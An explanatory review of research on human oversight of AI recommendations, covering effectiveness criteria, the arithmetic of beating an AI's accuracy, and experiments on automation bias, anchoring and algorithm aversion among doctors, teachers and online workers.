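# Human oversight of AI decisions that humans cannot understand: deference, self-confidence and the case for showing the task context

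## What a human check on an AI decision is supposed to do

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that one or more people supervise an AI system and have the authority to change what it does or what happens as a result. Lawmakers and the writers of ethical guidelines in many countries ask for it where errors could do serious harm, such as in medicine, criminal justice or hiring. In its most common form, the system recommends a decision, and a person reviews the recommendation and makes the final decision.

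That last step is meant to improve outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, likewise calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Both standards require more than adding a person to the process.

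Gaube and colleagues give an example from radiology. A patient arrives in an emergency department after a fall, and the hospital takes a CT scan of the head. Software analyses the scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of acute haemorrhage, a fresh bleed inside the skull. A doctor looks at the scan and the software's output, then decides what to do. A missed bleed can delay urgent treatment, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary intervention. If the software gives a low probability and highlights nothing, the doctor can see that result but not how the software reached it.

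The doctor is the *reviewer*, the person who sees an AI recommendation and has the power to accept, change or reject it. The software is an *opaque system*, meaning that the reviewer cannot follow how it gets from input to recommendation.

### Why the reviewer cannot follow the system

The doctor may be in this position for different reasons. Perhaps nobody can follow the software, because a neural network turns the scan into a score through a very large number of learned numerical weights, and even its developers may be unable to explain that process in terms a radiologist would use. Perhaps the developers could explain it, but the vendor keeps the workings secret and the hospital gets only the score. Or the difficulty may be the scan itself, since a junior doctor with little training in reading head CTs might be unable to say whether there is a bleed even with the software's full workings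 on the screen.

These call for different remedies. A vendor can end secrecy by disclosing the workings, and researchers build explanation tools to try to make uninterpretable models easier to follow, but neither helps the junior doctor much. An experienced radiologist can often read the scan and judge the system's answer, even if nobody understands the system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats the understandability of the system and the reviewer's expertise in the task as separate factors.

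The information that a hospital can show the reviewer can be divided in the same way. A *model explanation* states or shows why the system made a recommendation, for example with a coloured overlay on the regions that raised the score. *Task context* is information about the situation itself, here the scan, the patient's age, the fall and the blood thinners in the medical record. The proposal to show reviewers the task context, alongside or instead of a model explanation, assumes that a person can check an answer without retracing how the system reached it.

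*Blind deference* is accepting a recommendation without judging for oneself whether it is right, as when a doctor glances at the low score and closes the file. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence, as when a doctor notices a suspicious bright patch but dismisses it because the score is low. *Overreliance* means accepting wrong recommendations, *underreliance* means rejecting right ones, and *appropriate reliance* means avoiding both.

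A doctor who blindly defers to an AI still reaches the correct decision when the AI is right, and with a very accurate system that doctor will appear to perform well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, does not count this as appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying.

*Self-confidence* is the reviewer's estimate of how likely their own judgement on the case is to be right. It matters most when the reviewer and the system disagree, because the reviewer must then choose between the two judgements. *Deciding first* means that the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's. It is one form of cognitive forcing, a set of procedures that require people to think a case through.

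### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues start from the aim of reducing risk and identify four conditions, all of which a reviewer must meet to be effective.

The reviewer first needs causal power, which is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. A radiologist has this power if a correction changes the treatment, but not if it goes into a log after the ward has already acted on the score. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button.

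The reviewer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. Opacity threatens this condition most directly, but the reviewer's knowledge need not be complete. A radiologist may know enough about bleeding in the brain to notice a bleed the system missed without knowing anything about the network's weights.

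Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and then follow through. Exhaustion and monotony both undermine it. Someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles will find it hard to stay attentive if nothing ever happens.

Finally, the reviewer must have fitting intentions, meaning that they must want to reduce the risk. The extreme case in the paper is a racist who oversees university admissions and uses the override to disadvantage applicants of colour. A more ordinary case is an employee who spots an error but lets it stand to avoid writing the report that every override requires.

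On this account, the first three conditions together make up moral responsibility, and an effective reviewer is someone who meets them and also has fitting intentions. If a hospital assigns a doctor to approve an opaque system's recommendations without any means of judging them, the doctor is therefore neither an effective reviewer nor morally responsible for the errors that get through, whatever the job description.

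Automation bias is particularly damaging here because it can weaken epistemic access, self-control and intentions at the same time. When a system has worked well for months, it is reasonable for an overseer to turn to other tasks, but the habit remains when the system fails. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act, which lists what an overseer must be able to do, covers interpreting the system's output but doesn't mention its input. The input is most of the task context for someone reviewing a head scan.

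The terms "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague, because oversight can be more or less effective, and a factory robot and an admissions tool need different degrees of it. That is sensible, but a hospital can't use these terms to find out whether its own reviewers are doing any good, and needs a comparison to do so.

### Two standards of success

The right comparison depends on what would happen otherwise. If the hospital would otherwise let the software decide alone, the reviewer and the software together must do better than the software alone. If doctors would otherwise read the scans without software, the two together must do at least as well as the *unaided baseline*, which is how well the reviewer does on the same cases without AI.

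*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for cases where a human and an AI together do better than the human alone, and "human–AI synergy" for cases where they do better than either alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds "impairment", where AI assistance makes people's decisions worse, and "automation", where the AI should replace the human decision.

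The unaided baseline is the natural standard where law or ethics rules out full automation. Many evaluations use only that baseline, which makes human review look better than it is, because a reviewer can match the AI's accuracy by accepting every decision it makes. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, address the same problem in tests of how well job candidates work with an AI assistant. They use the term "AI floor" for the success rate of a candidate who just submits the AI's output. They argue that test designers must estimate this floor before using a question, because a good score may otherwise reflect only the AI's ability.

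Gaube and colleagues set out three possible goals for human oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person must recognise inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, the person must also leave good outputs alone, and do both well enough that the person and the system together outperform either one alone.

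### The arithmetic of a yes/no decision

For a yes/no question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, a short calculation gives the exact condition for beating the AI. Count every error as equally bad for the moment. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. The reviewer wrongly overturns a share *f* of the right recommendations and corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones. The final decision is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens in *a*(1 − *f*) of all cases, or if the AI was wrong and the reviewer corrected it, which happens in (1 − *a*)*c* of them. So

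joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Subtracting *a*, the accuracy of the AI alone, leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*. The reviewer therefore beats the AI only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *af*.

Suppose the software is right on 90% of scans, and the reviewer overturns only 5% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 scans, the software gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The reviewer overturns 45 of the right answers and corrects 30 of the wrong ones. That leaves 885 correct decisions, fewer than the 900 the hospital would have had with no reviewer. To break even, the reviewer would have to correct 45% of the errors.

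Suppose the same reviewer checks weaker software that is right on only 60% of 1,000 scans. The reviewer wrongly overturns 30 of the 600 right answers and corrects 120 of the 400 wrong ones, so their joint accuracy is 69%. That is well above the AI alone. But if the reviewer scores 80% unaided, the combination fails the other standard, which is to beat the reviewer working alone, and the hospital would do better to switch the software off.

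Dividing the condition by *f*(1 − *a*) gives *c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*). The reviewer has to be more likely to overturn a wrong recommendation than a right one, by a factor greater than the odds that the AI is right. Those odds are 9 at 90% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy. At 99%, a reviewer who overturns 5% of right recommendations cannot beat the AI even by catching every error. The condition therefore gets harder to meet as the AI improves, and a reviewer whose habits worked with last year's model may lower overall accuracy with this year's.

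Accuracy counts all errors equally, though, and in medicine they are usually not equally harmful. If the 30 rescues in the first example were all missed bleeds, and the 45 spoiled answers each sent a healthy patient for a second scan, most hospitals would gladly accept the trade, although accuracy fell. If instead the reviewer dismissed 45 real bleeds to spare 30 healthy patients a second scan, accuracy would still be 0.885, but the review would have done far more harm than good. The aim of oversight is to reduce harm, and accuracy is a good proxy for harm only when the two kinds of error are about equally harmful.

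### How researchers measure reliance

To measure *f* and *c*, a researcher has to know which recommendations were right and what the reviewer did with each of them. Many studies use cruder measures. The simplest is the acceptance rate, or agreement fraction, which is how often the final decision matches the recommendation. This rate is not very informative by itself. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that when a system is right in 66.7% of cases and a reviewer accepts 66.7% of its recommendations, joint accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%, depending on how many of the system's errors are among the rejected recommendations.

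*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three signs that people accept an AI system's suggestions too often. Their acceptance rate may be higher than the system's accuracy, or it may be higher for incorrect suggestions than for correct ones. The most telling sign is that people accept wrong suggestions in cases they would have got right alone more often than they accept right suggestions in cases they would have got wrong.

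That last comparison requires a record of what the person thought before the advice. The usual method is to have participants decide, show them the AI's recommendation, and let them revise. The switch fraction is how often they change their answer. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) used a variant of this method. Participants classified a set of images without help and did so again in a later session with simulated AI advice, so each person supplied their own unaided baseline.

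Only disagreements give evidence of reliance. If the doctor already thinks there is no bleed and the software agrees, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on it. When the two disagree on a yes/no question, one of them is right and the doctor can either keep or change their answer, so there are four possible outcomes. The table is adapted from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), with "underreliance" in place of that paper's term "incorrect self-reliance".

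| Reviewer's first judgement | AI recommendation | Reviewer keeps the first judgement | Reviewer switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Correct AI reliance |

Two rates summarise the table. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the upper row in which the reviewers keep their own answer, and relative AI reliance is the share in the lower row in which they switch to the AI's. Overreliance has a narrower meaning here than in older studies, which counted every AI error that reviewers accepted, including those they would have made anyway.

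The choice of measure can reverse a result. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, one group saw the AI's advice together with the faces, and another made a first decision before seeing any advice. When the advice was correct, the group that saw it from the start agreed with the AI more often. But the other group's first decisions already matched the AI's in 89% of cases with correct advice and 26% of cases with incorrect advice. Once the researchers accounted for those matches, agreement was higher in the group that decided first.

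*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, ranging from skin cancer and colonoscopy to deepfakes and predictions of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with it, they took its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

The two kinds of disagreement made up 21% and 13% of all cases. With these shares, the figures can be put into the formula above. Reviewers rejected about 18% of right recommendations and corrected about 45% of wrong ones, which gives a joint accuracy of about 0.74. People alone would have scored about 0.69 and the AI alone 0.77, so the advice made people more accurate, but the final decisions were slightly worse than the AI's own. Even if reviewers had rejected every wrong recommendation they disagreed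 with, joint accuracy would have been only about 0.76, because they made the same error as the AI in the other cases where it was wrong. These are averages over very different tasks, and in some of the ten datasets people with advice did outperform the AI.

In these data people leaned towards their own view. That could mean that they were stubborn, or that they could not tell good advice from bad, or both. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for separating what an observer can perceive from how readily the observer responds, keeps these apart. Let *H* be the share of right recommendations that the reviewer accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones. With *z* as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve,

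sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and criterion = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity is the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The criterion measures response bias, the general inclination to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality. It is negative when the reviewer accepts readily and positive when the reviewer resists. For disputed cases in the pooled data, *H* was 0.34 and *F* was 0.20, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about 0.63. People were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to accept either.

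The two faults need different remedies. In one dataset, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues conclude that these people should simply have taken more advice. In another dataset, people judging whether book reviews were positive or negative scored 88% against the AI's 84%. Their response bias was already close to neutral, so only getting better at spotting the AI's errors would have helped much.

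The same formulas can be applied to the reviewer from the 90% example, using all recommendations instead of only the disputed ones. That reviewer accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. If the theory's standard assumptions hold, a reviewer with the same sensitivity could do slightly better than the AI, but only by intervening far less. In 1,000 scans, this reviewer would overturn about 5 right answers instead of 45 and correct about 8 wrong ones instead of 30, for an accuracy of 0.903. Intervening less would stop the reviewer from lowering accuracy, but almost no further gain is possible unless the reviewer gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

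Telling people to be more suspicious may not help them tell good advice from bad. Peters and Scharlau instructed half of their 131 participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice critically, and these participants performed worse than those given neutral instructions.

A shift in response bias can also fail to show up in accuracy figures. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But all three groups that received recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, with criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the group without AI, and people with more knowledge of the task shifted just as much. The criterion here applies to judging whether the theme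 is present, not to accepting the AI's advice. A similar shift in the head-scan example would mean that doctors with the software get as many cases right as doctors without it, but raise more false alarms and miss fewer bleeds.

A human overseer needs to detect the system's errors. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) define sensitivity as how well people can detect errors, and response bias as their tendency to report an error on given evidence. They count unfair outputs as errors, so researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can count errors. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in terms of losses. They compare real people with an idealised decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information, and divide the shortfall into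 losses from relying on the AI too much or too little overall and losses from failing to distinguish between cases.

All these measures share the weakness that somebody must know the right answer. They also come from rather artificial settings. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and in 20, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Most hospitals and offices do not work like that. Deciding first is also a proposed remedy for overreliance, so these experiments may understate how often people defer when the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

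### What happens on average

In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments from the record up to mid-2023, with 370 effect sizes in total. Each experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The differences are given as Hedges' *g*, which uses standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be compared. The human-AI combinations did clearly better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

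The average combines two opposite results. The combination did better than either alone where humans outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed humans (*g* = −0.54). Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate in both tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to defer to it. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To get from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors.

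Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Part of the explanation is also arithmetic, since a reviewer who wrongly overrides a given share of the AI's correct decisions must catch a larger share of its errors to compensate as the AI improves. The type of task mattered as well. When people chose among fixed options, as a reviewer does, the combination performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created open-ended content, the estimate was positive but not significantly different from zero.

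Most of the AI in that analysis was not generative, and systems have changed a lot since, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI. They used an almost entirely new set of studies, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of October 2026. Human-AI combinations again beat humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but fell short of the better of the human or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). Combinations did better where the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers present this association as a lead for future experiments, not as a proven cause.

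The update has limits that matter for the head-scan case. It leaves out simple predictive models, so the older analysis is in some respects a closer match for software that returns a probability. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage. Results vary so widely between experiments that the averages are of little use for predicting what would happen at any particular hospital. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI working alone, so the other nine in ten can show whether AI helped people but not whether those people improved on the AI.

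## How reviewers come to accept wrong recommendations

Suppose the software in the head-scan example misses a bleed. Its low score is already on the screen when the doctor opens the scan, so the doctor initially assumes the scan is clear and looks at it less thoroughly. Disputing the score would take extra work, and the software has been right for weeks. Because it is seldom wrong, the doctor has also had little practice recognising its mistakes. Each of these steps is a plausible cause of automation bias, but some are supported by much better evidence than others.

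In the best-known experiment on the problem, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so for 82.3% and 45.5%.

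Nobody in the experiment read without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. The figures therefore don't show how far the readers fell below their unaided accuracy, and part of the gap between their accuracy with right and wrong suggestions comes from the help the right ones gave. There were 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, so a reader who copied them all would have scored 70%. Inexperienced readers scored about 62% and very experienced ones about 71%. The inexperienced readers did worse than copying because they went wrong on most of the bad suggestions and also departed from about a fifth of the good ones.

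Dratsch and colleagues showed that even experts can be led to accept wrong recommendations, but their percentages can't be used to estimate how often this happens in a screening clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI error rate in the study, 12 in 40, is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

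### Starting from the AI's answer

*Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move from their own estimate towards the AI's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI's estimate − own estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, then sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it.

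In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with a working AI that showed them its estimate and the cells it had detected. About half of the AI's analyses were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. In a regression predicting the experts' final answers, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44.

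A weight near one half is not a mistake in itself, since someone with two independent and equally good estimates should average them. But the AI's figure also influenced the experts when it was poor. It influenced them less in those cases, which suggests they had some sense of which figures to distrust, though they could not disregard them.

On average the AI still helped, reducing the experts' mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had no time limit. But laboratories use these estimates to decide whether a sample holds enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, and that decision depends on which side of a threshold the estimate falls. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25%. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided readings (7%), an expert who had been on the right side alone joined the AI on the wrong side. In 29 readings an expert joined the AI on the right side after being wrong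 alone, so moves across the threshold towards the AI did slightly more harm than good.

The 7% is a share of all readings, including those in which the AI was right, so when the AI was wrong, the experts followed it more than 7% of the time. However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert may give a different estimate two weeks later anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

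Half of the readings had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without. In those cases, the experts' mean error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but with so few cases this is weak evidence at most that time pressure made the errors larger. Across all readings, the experts gave the AI's figure more weight when they were short of time. More experienced experts relied on the AI slightly less, as did those who had felt surer of their unaided estimates.

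Reviewers may also move towards the AI's answer because they have taken a proper second look. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports the reasons radiology residents gave for changing a rating after they saw an AI's output. Sometimes the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and about as often they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

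### Passing over contrary evidence

Someone who starts from the AI's answer may also gather less evidence that could overturn it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) studied this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 participants, all of whom said they were doctors. Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease and decided for each one whether to give an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

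The classification had no bearing on whether patients recovered in either experiment. In the first, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each labelled group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1: drug works equally well for both groups | Experiment 2: drug does nothing |
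|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The participants' choices shaped what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average participant left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. Participants also saw more recoveries after treatment in this group simply because they had treated more of its patients. Similarly, a hospital that follows up only the scans its software flags never finds out how many bleeds the software missed.

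Thin evidence does not fully explain these ratings. In the second experiment, the average participant treated about 11 "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated, which was enough to notice that the drug made no difference. Participants still rated it at 47. Vinas and colleagues attribute such ratings partly to an illusion of causality, in which people credit a treatment because treatment and recovery are both common.

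The researchers also concede that following the labels may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was validated, and medical training teaches doctors to respect established classifications. This is a good defence of the early treatment decisions, but it is less convincing for the ratings, which participants gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The effect may not be specific to AI, since the same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public when the task did not present the classification as an AI's work. Neither experiment included a group that saw no labels.

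### Wrong flags and missing flags

Human-factors researchers divide the errors that automation causes into two kinds. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong output, as Dratsch's radiologists did. In an *omission error*, a person misses something because the system did not point it out. Reviewers check for them differently. If software marks a harmless patch on a head scan as a bleed, the doctor can look at that patch and dismiss it. If it marks nothing, the doctor can only catch a missed bleed by searching the whole scan unaided, which loses the time the software was supposed to save.

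Mammogram readers can miss more cancers when AI fails to flag them. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 10 breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts, as Sánchez describes. Among cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The cases were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the fall. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that in these cases the readers' eyes rested on fewer points and for less time.

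The same readers also spent less time looking at cases where the AI raised a false alarm, but according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026) they still recognised most healthy breasts as healthy. The experiment was small and artificial, with ten readers and a test set rich in AI errors, but it included a comparison with unaided reading, which the study by Dratsch and colleagues lacked.

False alarms mislead less experienced people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the blood vessels of the brain, on 20 scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked normal vessels as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced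 readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to help readers reject a false mark in a place they can inspect. It helped the screening readers much less when nothing on the screen showed them where to look.

### The cost of saying no

Reviewers can often accept a recommendation with one click but need more to reject it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this difference matters, using 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Half of the workers had to correct any figure they thought was wrong, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The researchers had written the figures and scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

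Workers who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for who the workers were and how long they took. In signal detection terms, the extra work shifted the workers' criterion towards acceptance but barely changed their ability to tell right figures from wrong ones. A hospital that makes doctors justify every override should expect a similar shift. With a very accurate system, the shift could raise overall accuracy, since most of the overrides it prevents would have been mistaken, but more of the system's errors would reach patients.

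Beck and colleagues varied the effort needed to reject a figure, but their results by type of error are more informative about the effort needed to find out whether it is wrong. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, both of which they could check by looking at the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, although every screen showed a summary of them. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no measurable difference. The bonus was only £0.75, but the pattern suggests that many workers accepted errors because they could not recognise them, rather than because they did not make the effort.

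Workers with a low opinion of AI and automation were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors through, although they also rejected more correct figures. This seems to conflict with Peters and Scharlau's finding that telling people to be sceptical made them perform worse, but an instruction to be sceptical is different from an attitude someone already holds. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes in a survey a week earlier, which fewer than half of the workers took. The sceptical workers may also have differed from the others in ways the survey did not capture.

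### Good records and rare errors

Reviewers have a reason to check less when a system is usually right. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Their own experiment does not support this. The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half, yet the two groups treated the next seven almost identically. Three figures may be too few to build or destroy trust. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, but no group began with wrong ones, so their experiment can't show whether the good start mattered. None of these experiments lasted long enough to resemble conditions in a hospital, where the software might have worked reliably for months.

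There is even less direct evidence that rare errors leave reviewers out of practice, though the arithmetic makes it plausible. A doctor who reads 20 scans a day with software that is right 99% of the time encounters one error every five working days on average, and may never learn which scan it was. Experimenters can't wait that long, so they include more errors. In the experiments above, the AI was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms and 4 of 7 emissions figures. Such frequent errors may have made participants more wary than a radiologist in a clinic would be, in which case the experiments understate the danger.

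People do not always notice errors, even when they are common. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), participants classified samples with help from an AI that made errors. Afterwards, 93% of those warned about possible errors said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who had received no warning.

Wrong recommendations can mislead even reviewers who have been trained to evaluate them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, including how to assess their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers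 put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and named the right diagnosis as their top choice in 76.1% of cases. The doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% and named the right diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases.

The scores cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in those three, the loss there was about 23 points. The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable even when consulting the AI is voluntary. The training may still have helped, but there was no untrained group for comparison. No group worked without AI either, so the doctors who received flawed advice may have done worse than they would have alone, or they may only have missed out on the help that the other group got.

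### When people resist the AI

People also reject good advice from machines. *Algorithm aversion* is a tendency to distrust an algorithm's decisions and prefer a person's. In the research that Beck and colleagues review, people turned against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms were better than humans overall. Experimenters know this effect well enough to try to prevent it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants classified images with advice from an AI that was right 85% of the time. The researchers warned them that the AI might misclassify images that look easy to a person, so that one such mistake would not make them distrust it.

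Resistance was common among the pathologists too. They crossed the 25% threshold towards the AI in only 67 of 560 readings, and Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. On average, however, their estimates in the same experiment shifted strongly towards the AI's figures. These findings are compatible because an expert can move halfway towards a number without changing the decision that depends on it.

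Reviewers can also make worse decisions by rejecting good advice. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have scored higher by using its answers. Goh and colleagues suggested that some doctors had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, or had prompted the model badly, but the trial did not test either explanation.

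In *Do as AI say* (2021), another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found a more complicated pattern among 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which of them were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10 that supposedly came from a colleague or from an AI. The mark was always wrong, since the student deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. The teachers then gave their own mark.

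When the mark was too harsh, teachers deferred to it more if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. Their final marks were on average 1.59 points from the fair mark under the AI label and 1.39 points under the colleague label. The researchers' regression estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22% of the average distance under the colleague label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

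The teachers rated the AI well below the human colleague, in the lenient version by around two points on an eleven-point scale for ability, fairness and responsibility, so high regard for AI does not explain their deference. Among those who saw the harsh mark, the ones who thought the AI more capable and responsible left more of it in place, and these two perceptions statistically account for over half of the label's effect. But the teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. The experiment also shows that reviewers can make errors even when checking is easy. The list of right and wrong answers was on the screen, and the teachers were still well over a point off on average, even with a colleague's mark. Because every teacher saw a mark, we can't tell how much of that error was anchoring and how much was ordinary disagreement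 about grading.

### Which fault to expect

Reviewers are most likely to defer when they cannot easily tell that a recommendation is wrong. The inexperienced radiologists, the workers who did not understand the reporting rules, and the screening readers looking at an image with no flag on it were all in this position. Time pressure and extra work for each rejection also make deference more likely, as does showing the recommendation at the outset, because reviewers may then never form their own judgement.

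Reviewers are more likely to intervene too much when they already have an answer they believe in, when they have just seen the system make a mistake that looks stupid to a human, or when overriding has no downside for them. The people in Berger and colleagues' pooled data leaned towards their own view, and they had a first judgement to defend. However, the face-matching experiment showed that committing to an answer does not always produce resistance.

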